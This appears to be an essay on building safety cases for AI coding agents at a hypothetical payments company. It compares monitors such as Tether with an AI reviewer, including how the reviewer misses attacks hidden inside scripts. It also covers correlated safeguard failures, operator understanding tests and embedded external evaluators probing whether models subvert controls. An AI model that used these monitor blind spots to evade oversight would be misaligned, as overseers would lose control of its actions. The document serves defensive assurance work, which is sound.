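In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents six days, including a one-day extension, to answer the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents ran Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw and regularly sent their drafts to AI reviewers. The reviewers raised many of the criticisms that the papers' original authors later made, but listed the most serious ones among many minor ones. The agents responded to serious objections by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and they gave too much weight to the most lenient reviewer. The human experts rejected both of the agents' papers.

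The agents' own blind reviewer never accepted a draft, but both papers were poor, so we can't tell whether it judged them well or would reject anything. A company that wants an AI reviewer for its harness should test it on sound configurations as well as faulty ones, and count how often it ranks the worst fault near the top.

Research papers aren't harnesses, so this is indirect evidence about maintenance. In the study's one direct example, the researchers had to patch a bug in OpenClaw itself, though the agents handled nearly every technical obstacle on their own, including rented machines that kept crashing.

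Other AI reviewers, such as Claude Code's classifier, judge one action at a time. Sistla and colleagues tested an open-source version of that classifier, using Claude Sonnet 5, on the same runs as Tether.

| Monitor | Attacks caught (of 344) | Harmless runs stopped (of 1,590) |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 344 (100%) | 74 (4.7%) |
| AI reviewer, default rules | 315 (91.6%) | 155 (9.7%) |
| AI reviewer with Tether's policy as text | 307 (89.2%) | 55 (3.5%) |

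The comparison favours Tether, because it includes only attacks that Tether can model. Still, giving the reviewer the full policy led it to miss slightly more attacks, partly because it was inconsistent about which websites the policy allowed. It also missed attacks inside scripts, since the command that starts a script doesn't show what the script does. The reviewer sometimes gave different verdicts on the same run, so an assessor can't treat one correct verdict as proof that the next will be correct.

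L3M uses an AI reviewer, but the permissions still apply if the reviewer is fooled. When an agent proposes something that L3M can't undo or confine in advance, the reviewer can object or suggest a safer way to do the same job. A person decides only if the agent and the reviewer still disagree. Eisenach and colleagues call review "defence in depth, not a boundary" because the agent's stated reason may leave out where a piece of data came from.

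An AI reviewer can reduce how much people have to read, but someone still has to know the system well enough to recognise the one serious finding in a list of forty.

### Two records and a slow start

Traces let people investigate what the other safeguards missed, if the traces are accurate. *eBPF Runtime Observability for Codex CLI* (2026) points out that Codex's harness writes its own log, which may therefore differ from what actually happened. The article recommends a second record, made by the operating system, for regulated work and long unattended sessions.

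The two records are hard to match. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) observes that existing tools show either an agent's intent or its low-level operations, without connecting them. An investigator may have to search through 4,000 file operations to find the deletion that a prompt to tidy a folder didn't justify. The operating system's record can also show a request going to an outside tool server but not what the server then did, so somebody has to know which of the agent's effects happen on other machines and who keeps the logs there.

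Gradual release limits the damage from a change that nobody fully understands. For new security rules, InfoQ advises observing first, alerting second and enforcing last, and warns that a team that goes straight to enforcement may find that a rule has shut down its payment service. The payments company could run a new rule for two weeks, only recording what it would have blocked. The new rule blocks nothing during that time, so the old one has to stay on.

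The company could start a new version of the harness with a few sessions and add more if nothing goes wrong, but the trial has to be large enough for rare faults to appear. If a fault affects one session in 100, a trial of 50 sessions has only a 39% chance of including it (1 − 0.99⁵⁰), and reaching 95% takes about 300 sessions. These figures assume that the trial resembles normal use, so whoever designs it has to know about and include conditions such as the idle sessions that set off Claude Code's caching bug.

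### When one guarantee supplies the next assumption

Anyone writing a safety case that uses several of these methods has to explain how they combine. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving each layer a contract, under which the layer guarantees something with a certain probability if its assumption is true. One layer's guarantee then serves as the next layer's assumption.

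In one example, a carer tells a care-home robot to visit three rooms before 15:00, bring water to anyone who needs it, and leave people alone during rest periods.

- The user layer checks the plan against the request and the home's policies before the robot looks at its surroundings. It rejects a plan that forgets the water.
- The operational layer assumes that the plan is acceptable and checks whether the robot is fit to carry it out in present conditions. It removes one room, where a clinical procedure is under way.
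- The functional layer assumes that the robot is somewhere it may operate and controls its movements. It stops the robot when a resident steps into the corridor.

Bensalem and colleagues argue that no single check could do all this, because the necessary information becomes available at different times. Nobody can know during planning that a resident will step out. Nor can anyone know then what a coding agent's script will delete if that is determined only when the script runs.

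The probability that the whole system is safe is the product of three probabilities: that the user layer holds, that the operational layer holds given that the user layer did, and that the functional layer holds given that the other two did. If each is 0.99, the result is about 0.970. The layers don't have to be independent, because the second and third probabilities are conditional on the earlier layers holding.

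For the payments company, the layers could be a check that the person asking is allowed to request the deployment, a check that the machine has loaded the approved configuration, and a sandbox that holds during the run. At ten deployments a day, a 0.970 probability that all three layers hold would mean about three failures every ten days. To reduce that to one failure in 1,000 deployments, each layer would have to hold with a probability of about 0.9997.

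The links between layers matter as much as the numbers. Suppose the first layer guarantees that the plan doesn't mention the customer database, and the next relies on the assumption that the plan doesn't touch it. The plan could run a script that changes the database without mentioning it. Both layers could then meet their contracts, but multiplying their numbers would still be meaningless. Someone has to compare each guarantee with the assumption it is supposed to support.

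Bensalem and colleagues leave several problems open:

- **Estimating the probabilities.** Ordinary statistics would need about 300 independent trials without a failure to give 95% confidence in a figure of 0.99. The steps in an agent's run depend on one another, so standard methods don't apply directly. The uncertainty also grows as layers are combined, and a new model means measuring everything again.
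- **Changing conditions.** A contract promises nothing once its assumption fails. The researchers would like guarantees to weaken gradually as conditions move away from those in the tests, but that requires a measure of how far apart two plans are in meaning, and none exists.
- **Several agents.** The user layer checks a request from a person. It doesn't cover messages from other agents, which could mislead an agent without containing any openly harmful instruction.
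- **Shared models.** If the same model works in several layers, one weakness could make them all fail at once.

All three layers in this chain have to hold, so the simple estimate of 97% is too pessimistic if their failures tend to coincide. If they always failed together, the system would be safe 99% of the time. For safeguards that back each other up, coinciding failures make the simple estimate too optimistic.

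### One setting that disables two checks

Suppose two checks each miss 10% of bad actions, and a bad action does harm only if both miss it. If the misses are independent, both checks miss 0.10 × 0.10, or 1%, of them.

Now suppose that both checks read the name of the live database from the same settings file, and that the file is out of date 5% of the time. When it is, both checks look for a database that no longer exists and miss every bad action. The rest of the time, together they miss 1%, as before. The pair therefore misses 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0595, or about 6% of bad actions, six times as many as the team expected.

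Testing each check separately wouldn't reveal this. With an up-to-date file, each would show a miss rate of 10%, and a careful engineer would multiply the two and report 1%. Better checks would barely help. If the company replaced one with a version that missed only 1%, the pair would still miss about 5.1%. Once somebody noticed the shared file, the company could give each check its own source for the name, which would bring the figure close to 1% unless both sources went out of date together.

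Software can find some of these connections, for example by listing every file that two checks both read. Others don't appear in the code. An AI reviewer may have the same blind spots as the agent because both use the same model. One administrator may be able to turn off both the hook and the permission rule. The person who approves deployments may also grant exceptions to the sandbox, and may rush both decisions.

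For this reason, a safety case needs an account of how its safeguards could fail together, written by someone who can defend it. It can be short. If the payments company relies on an approval rule, a hook, a sandbox and an AI reviewer, there are six pairs to go through, which would take an hour at ten minutes each. The writer should also ask which single change would disable three or all four safeguards. The company can then design a test for each shared file, model, account or person this review finds. For instance, it could delete the settings file on a spare machine and ask the agent to deploy. Both checks should then refuse every deployment until someone restores the file.

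## Testing understanding and writing the requirement

A company can test its safeguards by breaking them on a spare machine, but its safety case also includes claims about people. The easiest evidence to collect for those claims is a signed statement that an operator has read the manual, or a record that they attended a course. Either one shows only that the operator received the information. Knight Capital's staff also received information, in 97 emails that nobody treated as alerts.

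### Why people think they understand

Asking operators how well they understand the agent is not much better. In *The misunderstood limits of folk science* (2002), the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked students to rate their understanding of everyday devices such as zips, locks and flush toilets. After trying to write out, step by step, how some of the devices worked, the students rated themselves lower. Ratings fell much less for facts, such as capital cities, and for procedures, such as recipes. People can tell fairly well whether they know how to do something, but they overestimate how well they understand the way devices work.

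Rozenblit and Keil linked the overconfidence partly to devices with many visible parts, because people mistake seeing the parts for knowing how they interact. An agent that narrates its work in plain English could easily encourage the same mistake. The effect may not be the same size in trained operators as in untrained students rating how well they understand toilets. But asking operators to explain how the system works takes little effort and reveals gaps that a self-rating misses.

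Understanding is also weaker when an AI did the work. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin, 52 mostly junior programmers completed tasks with a Python library that was new to them. Half could use an AI assistant. In a quiz on the library afterwards, the assisted group averaged 50% and the others 67%, with the widest gap on questions about debugging. The assistant saved them about two minutes, a difference that chance could explain. People who asked the assistant to explain things did better than people who handed over the task. The experiment was small and tested people soon after they first used the library, so it can't show what a month of use would have taught them.

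An earlier experiment, *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2023) by Neil Perry and colleagues, also measured confidence. Participants with an assistant wrote less secure code overall and were more likely to believe that their code was secure. Today's models write far better code than the one in that study, but the false confidence is still a reason for an assessor to ask who wrote each of the payments company's six hooks. If the agent wrote them and an administrator accepted them after a glance, the administrator's name in the inventory is little evidence that the administrator understands them until someone tests that understanding.

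### Three tests

In a prediction test, the operator reads about a request that the agent might make and writes down whether the harness will run it, hold it for approval or refuse it. An examiner then makes the same request on a spare copy of the effective configuration and compares the result. The cases have to be new to the operator. For the payments company they might include:

- The main agent tries to deploy on a Friday, when a hook blocks deployments.
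- A background subagent runs the same command on a Tuesday.
- The agent writes a script that edits the payments folder, then asks to run the script.
- A tool from a newly connected server offers to publish a page.

The test covers what the agent will be *allowed* to do because nobody can reliably predict what the model will choose to do. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 262 papers, lists five ways in which agents break the assumptions of ordinary software testing, one of which is that the same starting point can lead to different sequences of actions. A permission rule is ordinary code and should give the same result each time. If a classifier decides instead, the examiner can run the case ten times and ask the operator to predict only whether the classifier will let the action through at least once.

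Planted-fault drills test diagnosis. Somebody outside the team damages a spare copy of the agent's configuration, perhaps by writing an approval rule that omits subagents or by pointing two checks at an outdated settings file. Participants get the configuration and a trace, and have a fixed time to find the fault and explain what harm it could cause. The explanation matters because someone could clear the fault by reinstalling everything and learn nothing. A few of the copies should have no fault, or the drill will reward people who raise an alarm every time. Administrators need this drill more than the programmers who supervise sessions do.

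The programmers do need stop-and-recover drills. The agent, or an examiner imitating it, starts a harmful change on a test system without warning. Timing starts when the change begins, not at the first alert, because the damage begins with the change. Timing ends when the operator has halted the agent, checked that no subagent is still working and restored the previous version. The time limit should depend on how much harm the agent could do before it is stopped. An agent that makes one tool call every ten seconds makes 90 calls in 15 minutes, so a 15-minute limit makes sense only if the company can tolerate 90 wrong actions or restrict what they do.

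### What a score supports

A perfect score on a short test is weaker evidence than it looks. If an operator's true accuracy is *p*, the chance of getting *n* predictions right in a row is *pⁿ*. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives 0.05^(1/*n*), the lowest accuracy consistent with a perfect score at 95% confidence. For 20 correct answers out of 20, this is about 86%. An operator who is wrong one time in seven would still get a perfect score on about one in 20 such tests.

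| Result | Score | Lower bound at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 100% | 74% |
| 20 of 20 | 100% | 86% |
| 59 of 59 | 100% | 95% |
| 92 of 93 | 99% | 95% |
| 9 of 12 | 75% | 47% |

The last row could be a planted-fault drill. A team might find 9 of 12 faults (75%), but a team that normally finds only 47% would do at least that well one time in 20. People can learn what they don't know from a drill of this size, but 12 faults are too few to support a detection rate in a safety case.

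Showing 95% accuracy takes 59 correct answers in a row, or about two hours at two minutes each. A good operator who is right 99% of the time has only a 55% chance of getting all 59 right. With 93 cases and one permitted error, the same operator passes 76% of the time, but the test takes about an hour longer.

A company can save time by pooling operators' test results. If ten operators each answer 20 different cases without a mistake, the 200 correct answers support an average accuracy of at least 98.5% for the group. Each operator's own 20 answers support only 86% for that person, so pooled results are better evidence for a claim about whoever is on duty than for a claim about a particular approver.

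These figures assume that the examiner draws cases at random from the situations the claim covers, and that the answers are independent. Fifty-nine variations on one deployment rule are closer to one question than to 59. Cases drawn from old traces will be mostly routine. The payments company could instead start from its 12 critical items and test each one in every combination of main agent or subagent, fresh session or after compaction, and standard machine or one with an extra tool server, which gives 12 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 96 situations. A sample from these measures how well operators know the dangerous parts of the agent, rather than their accuracy on an ordinary day.

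### Passing without understanding

An operator can score well on these tests without cheating and without understanding the harness. If the harness allows 90% of the requests in a test, an operator who answers "allowed" every time scores 90%. So the examiner should score each kind of outcome separately and count the dangerous mistakes, in which the operator expected a refusal or an approval prompt but the harness ran the command.

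Repeat attempts inflate test results. An operator with 90% accuracy has a 12% chance of a perfect score on 20 new cases. With five attempts, the chance of at least one perfect score rises to 48%. A company that reports only the pass leaves out the failed attempts that readers need to interpret it.

Other tricks are more familiar. Colleagues pass on the questions, managers announce the drill the day before, and whoever plants the faults reuses the ones the team found last time. A weak operator can also be on leave during the test week. An assessor can prevent most of this by choosing the cases, setting the date and asking for the results of every attempt by everyone on the rota.

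Whether operators may ask an AI for help during the drill depends on the claim being tested. An administrator who uses an AI assistant to investigate faults at work should have it in the drill. A programmer who must approve or stop a deployment within minutes should have only what they would have at that moment.

### The payments company's safety case

Suppose the company runs Claude Code and has ten operators. Eight are programmers who supervise sessions and approve deployments, and two are administrators. The agent proposes ten deployments a day, or 2,500 in a year of 250 working days. Past records suggest that about 1% of proposals, or 25 a year, would damage the live payment system. The company considers one damaging deployment a year tolerable if it lasts more than 15 minutes, so its top claim is: *at most one deployment a year by the agent will damage the payment system for longer than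 15 minutes.*

Six claims support it.

| Claim | Main evidence | If operators misunderstand the harness |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The deployment command is the agent's only route to the live system | The inventory, account settings, attempts by other routes | Fails if the administrators overlook a route, such as a new tool server |
| 2. A permission rule holds every deployment until a programmer approves it | Trial deployments from the main agent and from subagents | Fails if an administrator wrote the rule too narrowly; the programmers' knowledge makes no difference |
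| 3. Approvers reject most harmful deployments | Harmful changes planted among real requests | Fails, for example if approvers rely on the agent's summary of a change |
| 4. Programmers stop and reverse a harmful deployment within 15 minutes | Timed drills | Fails if they stop the main agent and miss a subagent |
| 5. The configuration in force is the one the company tested | The morning comparison of prompts, tools and settings | Fails if the administrators misread a change as harmless |
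| 6. No single fault disables several safeguards | A written account of shared files, models, accounts and people, with a test for each | Fails if the author missed a connection |

Different claims depend on different people's understanding. Programmers don't need to know about the settings files behind claim 6, and claim 3 is no weaker if the administrators are bad at reading payment code.

The test results then have to support the number in the top claim. Suppose the approvers catch 9 of 12 planted changes and the programmers meet the limit in all ten stop drills. At those rates, approvers miss about six of the 25 harmful proposals a year, and programmers reverse all six in time. But if the true rates are at their lower bounds, approvers catch only 47% of harmful proposals, so about 13 a year go live, and programmers reverse only 74% of those in time. The remaining 3.4 a year do lasting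 damage, and the top claim fails.

Testing the approvers more would fix this slowly. Even if they caught 90 out of 120 planted changes, the estimate would only fall to about two a year. Stop drills would help more. If the programmers succeeded in 59 out of 59 drills, the lower bound on their success rate would be 95%, and of 13 harmful changes a year, about 0.7 would do lasting damage. This would take seven or eight drills per programmer, or about 15 hours in total at 15 minutes a drill. The calculation uses two bounds, each with a 5% chance of being wrong, so the overall confidence is at least 90%, not 95%.

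Changes that fool an approver are also probably harder to stop than others, since a change that looks harmless on the approval screen may look harmless in the live system too. The multiplication doesn't account for this, so the company should build its stop drills from the three planted changes that the approvers missed.

### The same case under the four versions

The hours below are based on reading 200 lines an hour and spending ten minutes on each pair of items. They don't include the time to design tests for each shared fault, which all four versions would need.

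| Version | What this company owes | Hours | Result with a closed engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-stack | Examinations for ten operators on all 500,000 or more lines of Claude Code and on all 32 items | At least 25,000 of reading | Fails |
| Team | An explanation from the owner of each item, a check of 496 pairs, and a named person for every layer of the engine | About 115, plus the vendor's time | Fails unless the vendor supplies the names |
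| Behavioural | Prediction tests for ten operators, planted changes for approvers, 59 stop drills | About 57 | Passes if the scores are high enough |
| Critical-parts | Explanations of 12 items, a check of 306 pairs, 12 planted faults for each administrator | About 81 | Fails while the approval rule depends on the engine |

The whole-stack version of the requirement fails before any examination, because operators are not allowed to read the source code. Switching to OpenCode would make the requirement possible to meet in principle, but at 1,000 hours for each of ten operators, the reading would take more than five years of one person's working time.

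Under the team version, the company can name an owner for each of its own items but nobody who can explain how Claude Code applies a permission rule to a subagent. Anthropic has people who can. A large customer might persuade Anthropic to name one and guarantee that the person will answer at midnight, but a small customer almost certainly couldn't. Whether a company met the requirement would then depend more on its bargaining power than on its safety.

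The behavioural version takes the fewest resources and needs no access to the source. But it gives claim 6 almost no support, because operators can score perfectly while the shared settings file is up to date, and the company could not learn from those scores about problems that arise when the file is out of date.

The critical-parts version addresses that weakness, but it is hard to meet for claim 2 because the engine is closed. The company wrote the permission rule, but Anthropic wrote the code that enforces it, and that code can clearly cause or prevent serious harm. Trial deployments help, but an assessor who knows nothing about the mechanism can infer only about 94% reliability from 50 successes.

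The company can solve this by moving the control to a small deployment service that it writes itself. It takes the password for the live system away from the agent and gives it to the service, which accepts a change only after a programmer approves it there. If the service has 1,500 lines of code, an administrator can read it in a working day. Claude Code then can't publish anything unapproved, whatever unknown faults it has, provided that it can't alter the service or approve its own requests. Claim 2 now depends on code that somebody at the company can explain, so the critical-parts version can pass even though the engine is still closed.

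The service does not support claims 3 and 4, which still depend on people, so the company also needs the behavioural tests. This brings the total to about 138 hours, less than a month of one engineer's time.

### Who can look inside a closed engine

Some controls can't move outside the engine. For example, only the harness can ensure that compaction keeps a particular instruction. The remaining option is for someone independent to inspect the engine on the customer's behalf, and AI companies have recently begun to give outsiders access.

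Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced employee-like access for a team from METR. Anthropic says it wants to narrow the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six evaluators have company equipment, a workspace and internal tools. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require some redactions.

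METR's first report from inside, on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research, showed how much those redactions can matter. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks and drew on about 15 interviews and internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose the redactions and say which findings depended on the redacted evidence.

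A committee of the British House of Commons then asked for the full text. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December because the material could help competitors, but accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day under the same title, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. Confidential disclosure would suit safety cases well, since an assessor has to see the evidence but does not need to publish it.

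OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Depending on the assessment, they may receive source code, monitoring systems and conversations with engineers, among other things, according to a company list quoted by the writer Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. He welcomes the choice of assessors but says the programme falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers agree.

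The terms differ between the four. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working inside OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to subvert the company's controls. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently, according to passages Mowshowitz quotes from Apollo. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit, starting in early December, to review OpenAI's alignment tests. Transluce's staff will see safety case documents, which few outsiders have seen. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for further access, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The unredacted report goes to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

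The main limitation for the payments company is that these assessments focus on models, their training and the laboratories' internal safeguards. The published plans include no commitment to check whether a permission rule in Claude Code or Codex applies to a customer's background subagents. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself. A permission rule is one of those controls, so the argument would support checking it.

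A useful finding for a customer would name the version, the property and the method. For example, an embedded assessor might write that they read version 2.1.322's code for applying permission rules to subagents and tried 200 ways to bypass it. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes.

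### Wording an assessor could apply

The following draft joins the behavioural version to the critical-parts version and applies them claim by claim.

1. This requirement applies to every claim in the safety case that would be false if a person misjudged what the agent could do, approved a harmful action, or failed to stop one in time. It also applies to every claim that relies on a barrier.
2. For each claim that relies on a person's judgement, the applicant must name the people concerned and list every mechanism in the harness that could mislead them, including mechanisms that act only in rare conditions.
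3. Those people must show, on the effective configuration, that they can do what the claim assumes: predict what the harness will allow, recognise a harmful request, or stop the agent and reverse its effects in time. The applicant must state the success rate that the claim needs. The lower bound of the test result, at 95% confidence, must reach that rate.
4. For each part of the agent system that could cause serious harm or disable a safeguard, the applicant must name someone who can explain the part in full. The applicant must also show that no other part can bypass it.
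5. If the source of such a part is closed, the applicant must either enforce the limit outside that part or supply the findings of an independent assessor who examined the version in use. The applicant's assessor must be able to read the evidence behind those findings, in confidence if necessary.
6. The assessor chooses the test cases and the dates. The applicant must report every attempt.

The assessor must refuse a claim if any of these is true:

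- The only evidence of understanding is a signature, an attendance record or the operators' opinion of themselves.
- The applicant can't produce the effective configuration, or tested people on a different one.
- An operator expected the harness to stop an action that could cause serious harm, the harness ran it, and the applicant has not since added a barrier or retested the operator.
- Several operators made the same mistake, and the applicant offers more training when it could remove the cause.

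The applicant must retest when:

- The model or the harness version changes.
- Anyone, including the agent, changes a part that clause 4 covers. Only the people and cases that the change affects need a new test.
- A routine check finds a change that nobody at the company made.
- An operator joins, or returns after three months away.
- An incident or near miss surprises an operator.
- Six months have passed since the last test.

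The six-month limit is a judgement, because there is little research to base it on. Mirto and colleagues found that only 14 of their 262 papers dealt mainly with whether evidence about an agent stays valid over time. Lee and colleagues observe that the owner of a third-party model may update it without notice, and the trigger for unexplained changes covers these updates.

Fully retesting ten operators after every monthly update would take 240 hours a year, at two hours of predictions per operator each time. The payments company could instead give each operator 20 fresh cases after a routine update, which would take less than seven hours for the whole group. It could keep the longer test for a new model or a change to the approval service. The shorter test supports a claim about the group's average, so the company would have to limit its claim to that.

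Clause 4 will cause the most argument, because it requires somebody to decide which parts could cause serious harm. Applicants have an incentive to keep this list short. The assessor can challenge it by picking an omitted part, such as compaction or the memory file, and asking the applicant to show that the claim would still hold if that part behaved as badly as it could. If the applicant can't show this, the part belongs on the list.

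A refusal applies to one claim, and the applicant can respond by making the agent less powerful. If the payments company's approvers keep missing planted changes, the company can stop the agent from proposing deployments and let it prepare code that programmers review and release in the usual way. This is somewhat slower, but the case no longer needs claim 3.
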